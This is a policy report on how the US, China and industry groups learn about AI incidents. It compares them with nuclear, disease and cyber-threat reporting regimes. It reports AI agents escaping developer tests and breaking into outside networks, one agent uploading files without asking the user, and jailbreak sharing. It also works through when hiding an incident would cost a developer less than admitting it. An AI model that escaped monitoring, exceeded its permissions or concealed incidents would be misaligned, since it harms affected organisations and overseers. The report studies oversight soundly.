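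In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that could treat some state AI laws as overridden where they conflict with federal regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of the executive measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws. The three frontier AI laws remain law, and SB 53's text makes exceptions only where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

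Congress could override state AI laws more securely. A House draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. It would also have extended through fiscal 2035 the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the three-year block.

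A narrower House bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face attack. It would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in three areas, including incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, released an outline of a revised version that would leave more protective state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting. Trahan's Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

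Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the revised bill's prospects in the House. A federal duty is still far from certain, however, because their 56 Senate seats are four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill.

The disagreement over state laws need not prevent a federal reporting duty. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia wants states to keep their powers over matters such as fraud and children's safety, but accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. At the same event, Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, asked for a consistent national approach. Such a duty could satisfy both, although they would probably still disagree about how strong it should be and whether states could add to it.

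### What the federal government gets voluntarily

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. The voluntary accord that leading developers signed at the White House on 29 September does not require them to notify regulators, so it does not fill the gap left by the state laws. A developer could comply with the accord without telling the federal government about a breach abroad.

Asia Society explains that under the June executive order on early access to models, security agencies would use classified tests to decide which models qualify, based mainly on their hacking abilities. These tests could help officials judge how dangerous an escaped agent might be, but someone would still need to tell them that it had escaped.

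They would also need to know which agency should act. According to Asia Society, CAISI had the most experience of testing frontier models but no regulatory power, while the security agencies had more authority but less experience. The Energy Department had also run classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since April 2024. The Treasury led the talks with China but had only a small staff for the subject. A developer could therefore warn one part of the government promptly without the warning reaching the officials in contact with Beijing.

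In November, House members from both parties created another informal route by forming an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues say the caucus will use its members' contacts in industry and government to investigate the causes of incidents. It could press a reluctant company for answers, but it has no agreed role in warning foreign governments.

### China's reporting rules

China has several national rules that could require a report, but they do not clearly cover an agent that escapes from a developer's test. The interim measures on generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it, correct the model and report to the relevant authorities. The provider must also report users who use the service for illegal activities. The measures set no deadline in hours. They do not apply to systems that a company has developed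 but not offered to the public in China, so they probably would not cover an agent that broke out during an internal test.

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to prepare emergency plans, activate them when an incident endangers cybersecurity, and report the incident to the authorities. The national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025, add deadlines for incidents that officials classify as "relatively major" or worse. An operator of critical information infrastructure has one hour to inform its supervising authority and the police. Most other companies have four hours to inform the cyberspace office of their province. That office then has one hour to pass the most serious cases to the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

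These deadlines are much shorter than those in the American states, but they mainly apply to the organisation whose network is damaged. If an American agent disrupted a Chinese power company, the company would have to report within an hour. If a Chinese developer's agent disrupted an American power company, the damaged network would be abroad and belong to somebody else. The developer might have to report if its own systems were also damaged, but otherwise its duty is unclear.

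The CAC has other ways to learn about a developer's systems. Asia Society describes the CAC's registration process as the main clearance for generative AI services, and developers of foundational language models must undergo security assessments. The regulator also works with China's national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, and with emergency bodies linked to the industry and public security ministries. Those relationships could help officials question a developer after an incident, even where no rule requires an automatic report.

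Asia Society expects AI threat assessments from the CAC to reach China's top leadership quickly because Cai Qi, a close associate of Xi Jinping, sits on the party commission above the CAC. This judgement is based on the system's structure, since no public case shows how quickly news of an escaped agent travels through it. The news would also have to reach Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who leads the AI talks with the United States, or the Foreign Ministry, which lacks the rank to direct the CAC or the security agencies.

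Little is known about how Chinese companies report in practice. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 AI companies in the two countries. It found that 60% of the American companies published detailed information about new risks involving their products, services or customers, while none of the Chinese companies did. The review measured only public disclosure, so the Chinese companies may have told their government more than they published. Still, the findings give foreign governments little reason to expect to learn about Chinese incidents from company publications.

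New York's law could, in principle, provide some information about Chinese models, because it applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state and does not limit the reporting duty to American companies. A Chinese developer might therefore have to report to New York's financial regulator if its model passed the computing threshold and operated in the state. Enforcing that duty against a company with no American staff or assets would be difficult.

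### What each government could know within a day

The table covers the first 24 hours after someone discovers an incident. Every case except the first is based on the assumption that the victim's country treats the damage as serious.

| Incident | What the US federal government could know | What China's central government could know |
|---|---|---|
| A domestic developer finds that its agent entered a foreign network and did little damage | Only what the developer or an employee volunteers | Probably the same, unless the CAC asks |
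| A domestic developer finds that its agent has injured people abroad and still endangers others | The developer must tell a suitable authority under California's law, if the law covers it, but that authority need not be federal | Unclear, as no Chinese rule plainly covers harm to a foreign network |
| A domestic company finds a foreign agent damaging its network | Whatever the victim reports, as Hugging Face did, though cybersecurity rules may require some victims to report | Probably the damage within hours, but not necessarily whose agent caused it |

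Both governments are likely to learn more about attacks on their own networks than about what their companies' agents have done abroad. A channel used only to warn each other about their own companies' agents would therefore miss many incidents, so the governments should also use it to ask questions. If China found an unidentified agent in a hospital network, it could send the US the traces the agent had left and ask whether an American developer recognised them.

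American officials could put the question to the few companies that train frontier models, even without a reporting law. The companies might not have an answer within a day, but they would know what to search for.

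## Voluntary sharing among developers and through the OECD

Developers can also warn one another without going through a government. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have had a formal agreement to do so since March 2025. The agreement covers attacks on models and dangerous abilities in them, but it is less clear that it covers harm a member's own agents have done to others.

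### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum spent about a year working out the terms with its members' experts and lawyers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, only members can take part, and they share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting a model's training data
- threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work
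- capabilities of concern, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

If a researcher at one company finds a jailbreak that makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, her company can send it through the Forum's confidential channel to the people who build safeguards at other member companies. They can try it on their own models and block it if it works.

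Recipients may use what they learn for only nine purposes, all related to safety and security, which the Frontier Model Forum lists in its May 2026 brief. These include detecting attacks, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents. Recipients may also use the information to train a model, but only to close a known safety gap.

The Forum has published little about the steps in between, such as how quickly a member should send a warning or whether it can withhold one from a particular rival. Before the agreement, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse.

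The agreement leaves out problems common to AI in general, such as bias in a recruitment tool, because other channels exist for those. The Forum also takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. A member could describe an agent's escape as evidence of a dangerous capability, but none of the three categories clearly covers an escape whose main lesson was that the company had failed to monitor its tests.

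### What the members have shared

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to produce guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May it added that the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

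The Frontier Model Forum did not give the number of items shared, the time they took to arrive, or an example of a safeguard that a company changed. It is also the main source on its own performance. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board of six, one executive from each member company, so the people overseeing the scheme work for the companies that use it.

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, called the details of how the agreement was implemented and used "unclear". The February update named some types of material but left these details unresolved. Keeping the jailbreaks themselves secret is reasonable, but the Forum could publish how many warnings members had sent and how long they took.

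The break-ins of 2026 provide a rough outside check on the private channel. Anthropic's models had been breaking into real organisations' systems since April and Google's did so in May, but there is no public sign that either company warned other members before OpenAI's disclosure in July. Perhaps neither had noticed yet. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after the Hugging Face attack, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Public news of one company's failure therefore seems to have done more than the private channel to make developers look for such incidents.

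Logan Graham leads the team at Anthropic, a member company, that looks for dangerous abilities in its models. He told US lawmakers that companies needed channels for proactively sharing information with one another, Axios reported.

### Why rivals share threats more readily than failures

All developers have to defend against people who use jailbreaks. A company that warns the others about a jailbreak gives away little and can expect useful warnings in return.

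Evaluation results are more sensitive. Competitors can learn from a high score on an unreleased model how good it is and perhaps that it will soon go on sale. Attackers can learn which model to try. The Forum's members have partly addressed this problem for tests of biological knowledge by sorting information into three tiers: what the public can see, what only trusted experts can see, and what a company keeps to itself, even when it has agreed to cooperate with the others.

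Companies have the least reason to share their own failures. If a company reports a jailbreak that affects every developer, its competitors learn nothing they can use against it. If it reports that its monitoring was poor, they could use the report to win over its customers, and a regulator might also ask for it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies disclose and contain agent incidents, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary critical of the large developers.

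Competition law reinforces this pattern. Regulators worry about exchanges that could help rivals coordinate prices, products or release dates. Technical details of an attack reveal little about these, whereas the results and timetable of a pre-release test could reveal a good deal. American law also gives some protection to companies that share information about cyber threats, but it is less clear that this protection covers evaluation results or an agent's unprompted behaviour.

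The legal risk can stop companies from discussing even a threat they all face. According to a summary by the legislative news site Legis1, Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that antitrust constraints had prevented basic conversations about countering distillation, in which foreign developers train models on the output of American ones. The companies could evidently discuss the subject in general terms, since the Forum's *Publications* page lists a brief on it from February. A joint response would be riskier because, for example, an agreement among six competitors on which customers to refuse could look like a boycott.

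*Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) asks for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that a company had volunteered to an agency. Meserole has an interest in favorable guidance, but the request is sensible, because uncertainty alone can lead cautious lawyers to advise companies not to share. The FTC, which helps enforce competition law, might be hard to persuade. AI Central reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the large developers' safety campaign as a way of shutting out competitors.

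### Who is outside the agreement

All six members are American companies. A new member must have the resources to develop or deploy frontier models, a record of safety work and a clear intention to contribute. xAI, Mistral AI and the Chinese developers are not members. In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this.

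The Forum's published criteria do not mention nationality, but a Chinese developer seems unlikely to join soon. In his testimony, Meserole described distillation by foreign rivals as a threat to American infrastructure, and US agencies have accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba of the practice. The Forum's "threats" category covers information about people who manipulate members' models, so a Chinese member might receive evidence that competitors had collected about its own conduct.

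The exclusion leaves everyone less safe. If American and Chinese models had the same weakness, a warning through the Forum would reach six companies and leave the Chinese models exposed. Many of these are open models that people run worldwide, including in the United States. Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting that covers open models and the agents built on them. They cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads.

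On 4 August more than 120 organisations in an alliance led by Nvidia proposed a broader scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a draft under which organisations would report incidents and near misses confidentially, notify anyone affected promptly and analyse the causes together. No single company could control the findings. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in the article, expects near misses to be the most valuable part, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails "never gets published". Near misses are also what the Forum's categories handle worst. SAFE was still at an early stage in August, when its backers were inviting others to help write the rules.

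Anyone can read published reports, including the Chinese developers. In September OpenAI released six reports of unexpected behaviour in training and evaluation, along with a framework for investigating and disclosing such cases. In one case, an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user so that it would have a web page to cite. OpenAI still decides what to disclose under the framework. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* called the framework a step in the right direction but noted that it was internal and voluntary.

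### The Hiroshima Process and the OECD's other tools

The OECD runs a separate voluntary scheme for the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. In 2023, through the Hiroshima Process, the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. One of the code's actions is to work towards sharing information and reporting incidents responsibly. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework in which developers explain how they follow the code.

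The framework is a questionnaire on subjects such as how a company identifies risks, secures its models and governs itself. The questions on incidents cover whether the company keeps a record of its responses to incidents, how it shares information about vulnerabilities and misuse, and whether it reports incidents publicly. Twenty organisations had published answers by April 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese technology companies.

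A company can answer these questions fully by describing its procedures and the industry groups it belongs to, without mentioning any incidents. The answers are useful for comparing policies, but Australia would not have learned about the Medicare breach from them. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

People easily confuse this questionnaire with two other OECD projects.

| OECD project | What it contains | Where the information comes from |
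|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Descriptions of a developer's general practices | The developer |
| Common reporting framework for AI incidents | A standard set of 29 fields for describing one incident | Whoever adopts the format, such as a regulator |
| AI incidents monitor | A database of incidents and hazards | Press reports, which software collects and sorts |

Elmgren and Koh suggest adapting the common format for messages between the United States and China. Filling it in is voluntary. The monitor doesn't need developers' cooperation, but it can record only what journalists have found. It could not have included the Medicare breach until the Australian prime minister announced it.

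### How firm the developers' promises are

Two outside assessments tried to establish what developers had promised before the incidents of 2026. One of them, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores do not simply reflect an impossible standard.

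One criterion concerned sharing information with other companies and governments. Google DeepMind scored 50% on it, far above the median overall score for the policies, even though the wording of its policy allowed the company to share nothing and still comply. The assessors found similar wording throughout the policies, which used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development.

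They also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that a company may do more or less than its policy states. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 supports this, because its policy repeatedly uses the word "may" and so would have permitted both its prompt warning to Hugging Face and its late warning to Australia.

The Future of Life Institute looked more narrowly at incident reporting and found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic had promised to tell the US government if a model needed stronger protection than the second of its safety levels, but this depended on the model's abilities rather than on an incident. The institute found no comparable commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. When it surveyed OpenAI about incident response, the company described how it could withdraw a model or restrict its functions, which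 would control the damage but not inform others.

For the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the institute relied mainly on Chinese rules about illegal content. Z.ai also claimed in its survey response that it has a 24-hour protocol and named contacts for communicating with government agencies about particular risks. If that is accurate, at least one Chinese developer could alert its government quickly. No outsider has tested the arrangement.

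Both assessments are about a year old. California's reporting law has since taken effect, and by then most of the American developers had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which includes commitments to report incidents. A company may also have internal procedures that it does not publish.

### A dedicated centre, or an industry body

In July 2026 the agenda *AI Security Priorities* proposed a dedicated organisation for sharing AI security information, modelled on the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs) through which companies in finance, energy and healthcare already exchange warnings. The paper draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and other fields.

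The centre would collect information on incidents, near misses, vulnerabilities and practical lessons from developers, large companies that use AI, and government. It would remove identifying details where necessary, control who could see sensitive material and send out warnings before an analysis was complete. Membership fees would pay for it. Members might also have to contribute information to receive it, which would discourage free-riding.

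The proposal says the Forum has made a useful start but has gaps in its membership, its depth on security and its day-to-day operations. It also argues that speed matters, because a vulnerability found today may be irrelevant in a few months. Three of its authors work for Irregular, the contractor that ran the tests in which the Google and Meta incidents arose. Their disclosure statement says that several of the agenda's recommendations, such as more auditing, could bring Irregular business, but it does not list the sharing centre among them. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

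In his testimony a month earlier, Meserole argued instead that policymakers should improve existing channels, including the Forum's and those between developers and CAISI, because building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting new institutions. He also warned that too much technical information could make the important signals hard to find. These are good reasons to leave the exchange of jailbreaks with the companies, whose engineers know how to respond to them.

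They are weaker reasons for leaving incidents there. As GovAI notes, the public learned of the recent cases from developers' disclosures, companies that had been broken into, independent researchers and government testers. A private exchange among six companies would not have warned Hugging Face or Services Australia, which do not belong to it. A centre with a wider membership could at least have warned Hugging Face, but only if OpenAI had chosen to report its agents' behaviour in May. Contribution rules would make such reporting somewhat more likely but would not guarantee it.

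Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own industry body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that it is modelled on the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that its tasks would include setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. Meta and many developers of open models would be outside the first round of assessments, and some in the industry fear that the body could become a barrier to competitors.

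Common rules would be better than each company deciding for itself. But the companies that have had the most embarrassing incidents would be writing the definition of an incident, and foreign governments would have no say. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested starting another way, with a pilot in which interested countries would securely share lessons from serious failures and near misses, drawing on companies as well as governments. He was speaking at a meeting of leaders who had backed a call for stronger control of frontier AI. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* notes that neither the United States nor China had signed the call. Without them, the pilot would depend on foreign developers volunteering most of the information.

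## Older agreements on nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and cyberattacks

The oldest AI arrangements date from 2023 and 2024, so it is too early to tell how well such promises survive changes of government. For decades, countries have had agreements to warn one another about nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, and American companies have shared information about cyberattacks under a dedicated law since 2015. In both international systems, some warnings have come late or not at all.

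### The nuclear convention after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's contaminated shoes set off an alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear power station about 1,100 kilometres away. Swedish scientists traced the fallout to the Soviet Union, and diplomats asked Moscow about it. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening, nearly three days after the explosion.

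Governments agreed on a treaty within five months of the Chernobyl accident. They could move quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had published voluntary guidelines on the same subject in 1985, and partly because the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had a reputation to repair. He called for an international warning system in a televised speech on 14 May 1986. The agency's members adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (IAEA, 1986) at a special session that ended on 26 September. It took effect on 27 October, thirty days after the first three states had agreed to be bound by it.

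A state must give notice of an accident if it involves one of the listed civilian or military facilities or activities, such as a reactor or a waste store, and radioactive material has escaped or probably will. The release must also have crossed a border, or be able to cross one, and be potentially significant for another country's safety. The Convention sets no radiation level at which a release becomes significant, so the government that had the accident judges whether it matters abroad.

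The state reporting an accident must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, directly or through the agency, the countries that may be affected. This first notice must describe the accident and give its time and place. The state then supplies what it knows about the cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and any protective measures, and keeps this information up to date. Each country also names a contact point that must be available at all times.

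States may choose whether to report accidents outside the list, above all those involving nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers have said they would report such accidents voluntarily. The Convention does not fine states that report late or not at all.

A government that reports a nuclear accident gets other countries' measurements and can ask for expert help under a companion treaty. Reporting may also limit the damage to its trade. In May 1986, when little reliable information about the Chernobyl accident was available, the European Community banned fresh food from much of Eastern Europe.

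### How the convention worked at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down over the next few days. Japanese officials reported to the IAEA on the first day, so foreign governments did not have to infer the accident from fallout. But the IAEA later acknowledged that communication with Japan's official contact point was difficult at first. Communication improved after the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, visited Tokyo and the agency stationed liaison officers there.

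Much of the information came from the plant's private operator, TEPCO, and reached the IAEA through the Japanese government. TEPCO did not publicly acknowledge the meltdowns until May. In 2016 a panel appointed by the company found that TEPCO's president had told staff on 14 March 2011 not to use the term "core melt". The panel thought he had done so because he believed the prime minister's office wanted it. Naoto Kan, the prime minister at the time, denied giving any such instruction.

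Foreign governments could check some of what Japan told them. From 17 March, American aircraft mapped the contamination around the plant, and the US gave Japan the results. Officials at two Japanese agencies admitted the following year that they had failed to pass the maps on to the prime minister's office. Measurements from outside the plant could not show what was happening inside the reactors.

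Measurements also cannot force a country to admit to an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope. The IAEA asked countries for information, and none admitted to being the source. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, probably to the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied that there had been an accident there. The levels in Europe were harmless, so Russia may have had no duty to notify other countries even if the scientists were right.

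### The disease rules

China told the World Health Organization (WHO) about an outbreak of SARS, a deadly respiratory disease, only in February 2003, about three months after the first known cases. In 2005, the WHO adopted its current International Health Regulations, which extended reporting from a short list of diseases to almost any event that might endanger other countries.

Each country assesses outbreaks with a decision tool in Annex 2 of the Regulations. Four diseases always require a notice: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS and any new type of human influenza. For other events, officials ask four questions:

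- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO. A cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause would meet this test on the first two questions, before anyone had shown that it could spread. Officials therefore do not need to wait for harm abroad, whereas some of the thresholds proposed for AI incidents would require such harm before a report is due.

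The notification deadline is 24 hours, but WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* explains that this period starts when the country has assessed the event. A government can therefore gain time by assessing slowly. Under a separate annex, countries should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. WHO's 2023 compilation of proposed amendments shows that India, New Zealand and the United States wanted to add a 48-hour limit to the notification rule itself, as did Russia and Malaysia in slightly different words. The version of the rule that the Council of the European Union reproduced in 2024 has no such limit.

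Article 9 of the WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) lets the agency use reports from doctors, journalists, laboratories and other sources, even if the government concerned has reported nothing. The WHO must first ask the country to verify the report, and the country has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. If the country refuses to cooperate, the WHO may share the information with other governments when the danger justifies it.

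### What happened with COVID-19

The WHO first learned of COVID-19 through such sources. On 31 December 2019, its office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health commission's website, and its headquarters picked up a report from ProMED, an online disease-alert service. Because the WHO was allowed to use unofficial reports, it could ask China for information about a day later, on 1 January. It received details of 44 cases on 3 January.

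The WHO could ask questions, but it could not inspect hospitals or laboratories without China's consent. Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues, and on 3 January the national health authorities barred laboratories from publishing findings about the virus without permission. Other countries needed the virus's genome to develop tests. A Shanghai team had it by 5 January and released it on 11 January without official approval. On 13 January, Thailand confirmed the first case outside China, in a traveller from Wuhan.

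Wuhan announced no new cases between 6 and 16 January, while the city's legislature and then the province's held their annual meetings. Local officials had a motive to avoid bad news then, although the timing does not prove that they hid cases for that reason. Chinese officials publicly confirmed on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people, and Wuhan went into lockdown three days later.

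Researchers led by the University of Southampton used a model to estimate that China would have had 66% fewer COVID-19 cases by the end of February 2020 if it had introduced its control measures a week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had done so three weeks earlier. These estimates are for earlier action, which earlier notice makes possible but does not guarantee. Many governments did little for weeks after the WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January.

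Governments that report promptly are supposed to get the WHO's help and protection against unnecessary travel and trade restrictions. But within days of South Africa reporting the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, Britain, the United States and the European Union restricted travel from southern Africa. South African officials complained that other countries were punishing them for their openness, and AI developers that disclose break-ins run a similar risk.

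### The 2024 amendments and the American withdrawal

In June 2024, WHO members amended the Regulations to add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", require each country to name an authority to carry out the rules, and create a mechanism to help poorer countries pay for disease surveillance and other preparations. WHO notified governments of the changes on 19 September 2024, and they took effect a year later for the countries that had not rejected them (WHO, 2024).

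The United States rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations in July 2025. President Trump had already ordered the country's withdrawal from the World Health Organization on his first day back in office that January, citing the agency's handling of COVID-19 and the size of American contributions. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026. It is unclear how far the Regulations still bind the United States.

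COVID-19 strained the system twice, first when Chinese officials withheld information and later when the pandemic became an argument for American withdrawal. The US had wanted stricter deadlines during negotiations over the amendments, but it had rejected the amendments by the time they took effect. The Regulations have survived because nearly every other country remains a party. An agreement between two countries, like the US–China channel, would end if either left.

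### Legal protection for sharing cyber threats

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 works differently because the information comes mostly from companies, which choose whether to share it. (People often call the law CISA 2015, but it is separate from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.) A company that finds the address of a server attacking its network, for example, can send it to the government or to other companies.

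In return, the company gets several legal protections. A court must "promptly" dismiss a lawsuit over sharing that complied with the Act, according to the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) adds that companies are exempt from antitrust liability for this sharing, and that the public cannot obtain the information through disclosure laws. Companies must remove personal information before sharing. State governments may not use what they receive to regulate a company's lawful activities, although the information can inform new cybersecurity rules.

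The Act bars the federal government from demanding information under it, or from making a company's access to warnings or federal contracts depend on what the company contributes. It also sets no deadline for sharing. Recipients may discover that an indicator is false by comparing it with activity on their own networks, but if a company sends nothing, they may never learn that it had information to share.

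Legal protection has not been enough to keep companies in the government's automated exchange. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) that the number of participants fell 65%, from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024. The Act was in force throughout. The inspector general partly blamed weak recruitment.

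The volume of information also depended on very few suppliers. It fell sharply in 2022 after one federal participant stopped contributing. It then rose from about one million items in 2023 to more than ten million in 2024, mainly because one cybersecurity company joined. That company supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants. A sharing scheme for frontier AI would start with a handful of developers, so it could lose much of its information if one of them left.

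### The law's lapses

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years. Members of both parties supported an extension, but the law expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown, and has since depended on short-term extensions.

| Period | Legal status |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a funding law |
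| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a second funding law |
| October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a third funding law |

The main opponent of a long extension is Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the law. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he wants to add a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to the government's past contacts with those companies over posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. This separate dispute stopped the renewal of the law, which both parties broadly supported.

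Baker McKenzie's *CISA Liability Protections Terminate* (2025) cites a former defence official's prediction that sharing would "almost cease to exist overnight" after the first lapse. About a month later, Nick Andersen, a senior official at the cybersecurity agency, told reporters that sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). He credited established relationships, but expected harder conversations with companies after the shutdown.

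Andersen had an interest in saying that his agency's partnerships were working, but others have described a similarly small effect. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change". He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share. But Bloomberg Government's *Shutdown Exposes Companies to Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* reported that executives were reassessing what they disclosed.

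None of this evidence includes a count of what companies shared before and during the lapses. The lapses were also short, and companies could reasonably hope that Congress would restore their protection retroactively. It did so in February 2026, as *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains. The experience suggests that companies already used to sharing can cope with a brief gap in the law. It is weaker evidence of whether frontier developers, who are newer to sharing, would start sharing without protection.

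As of early December, the House had passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and define AI in the law, but the Senate had not passed its own version, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported on 30 November that another temporary funding law looked likely. That law could extend the Act again, as earlier ones had.

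The Treasury's Gold Eagle clearinghouse is an AI programme that brings companies and agencies together to find and repair software flaws quickly. Industry groups quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) said the administration had made clear that Gold Eagle relied on the cyber information-sharing law's protections.

The Act does not specifically address AI. Daniel thinks its definitions could already cover much of what AI companies need to share but would benefit from an update. If an escaped agent attacked a company, its developer could probably share the addresses and tools the agent had used as signs of a cyber threat. An explanation of why the developer's monitoring had failed would fit those definitions less easily, although other developers might learn more from it.

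### Where the comparison with AI fails

Radiation and disease cross borders and leave physical evidence that other countries can examine. Many AI incidents leave no comparable evidence, or only evidence that the developer alone can interpret.

| Event | What outsiders can often detect | What they usually need the supplier to tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Large reactor accident | Radioactive material in the air and its likely origin | The condition of the reactor and what may happen next |
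| Disease outbreak | Infected travellers and, from samples, the virus's genome | The number and spread of early cases |
| AI agent's break-in | Traces on the victim's network, if the victim notices | Whose agent it was and whether anyone instructed it |
| Near miss inside a developer's test | Usually nothing | That it happened at all |
| Dangerous result in a private evaluation | Nothing until others can test the model | The result and how the testers obtained it |

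The chance of being caught affects whether hiding an incident costs less than admitting it. Suppose that admitting an incident costs a developer $2 million in legal fees and lost business, while being caught hiding it costs $10 million. Hiding it costs less on average if the chance of being caught is below 20%, because 20% of $10 million is $2 million. A government that tries to hide a large reactor accident is almost certain to be caught, while a developer whose agent briefly entered a poorly monitored website may have only a few per cent chance of being caught.

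Legal protection can help by making it cheaper to admit an incident. If it halved the cost to $1 million, concealment would be cheaper only when the chance of discovery was below 10%. That might persuade a developer to report a break-in that the victim could plausibly notice, but probably not a near miss that no outsider could see. These sums are invented, and some companies will report for other reasons, including conscience, but the 2015 Act's approach seems weakest for the incidents that are hardest to detect.

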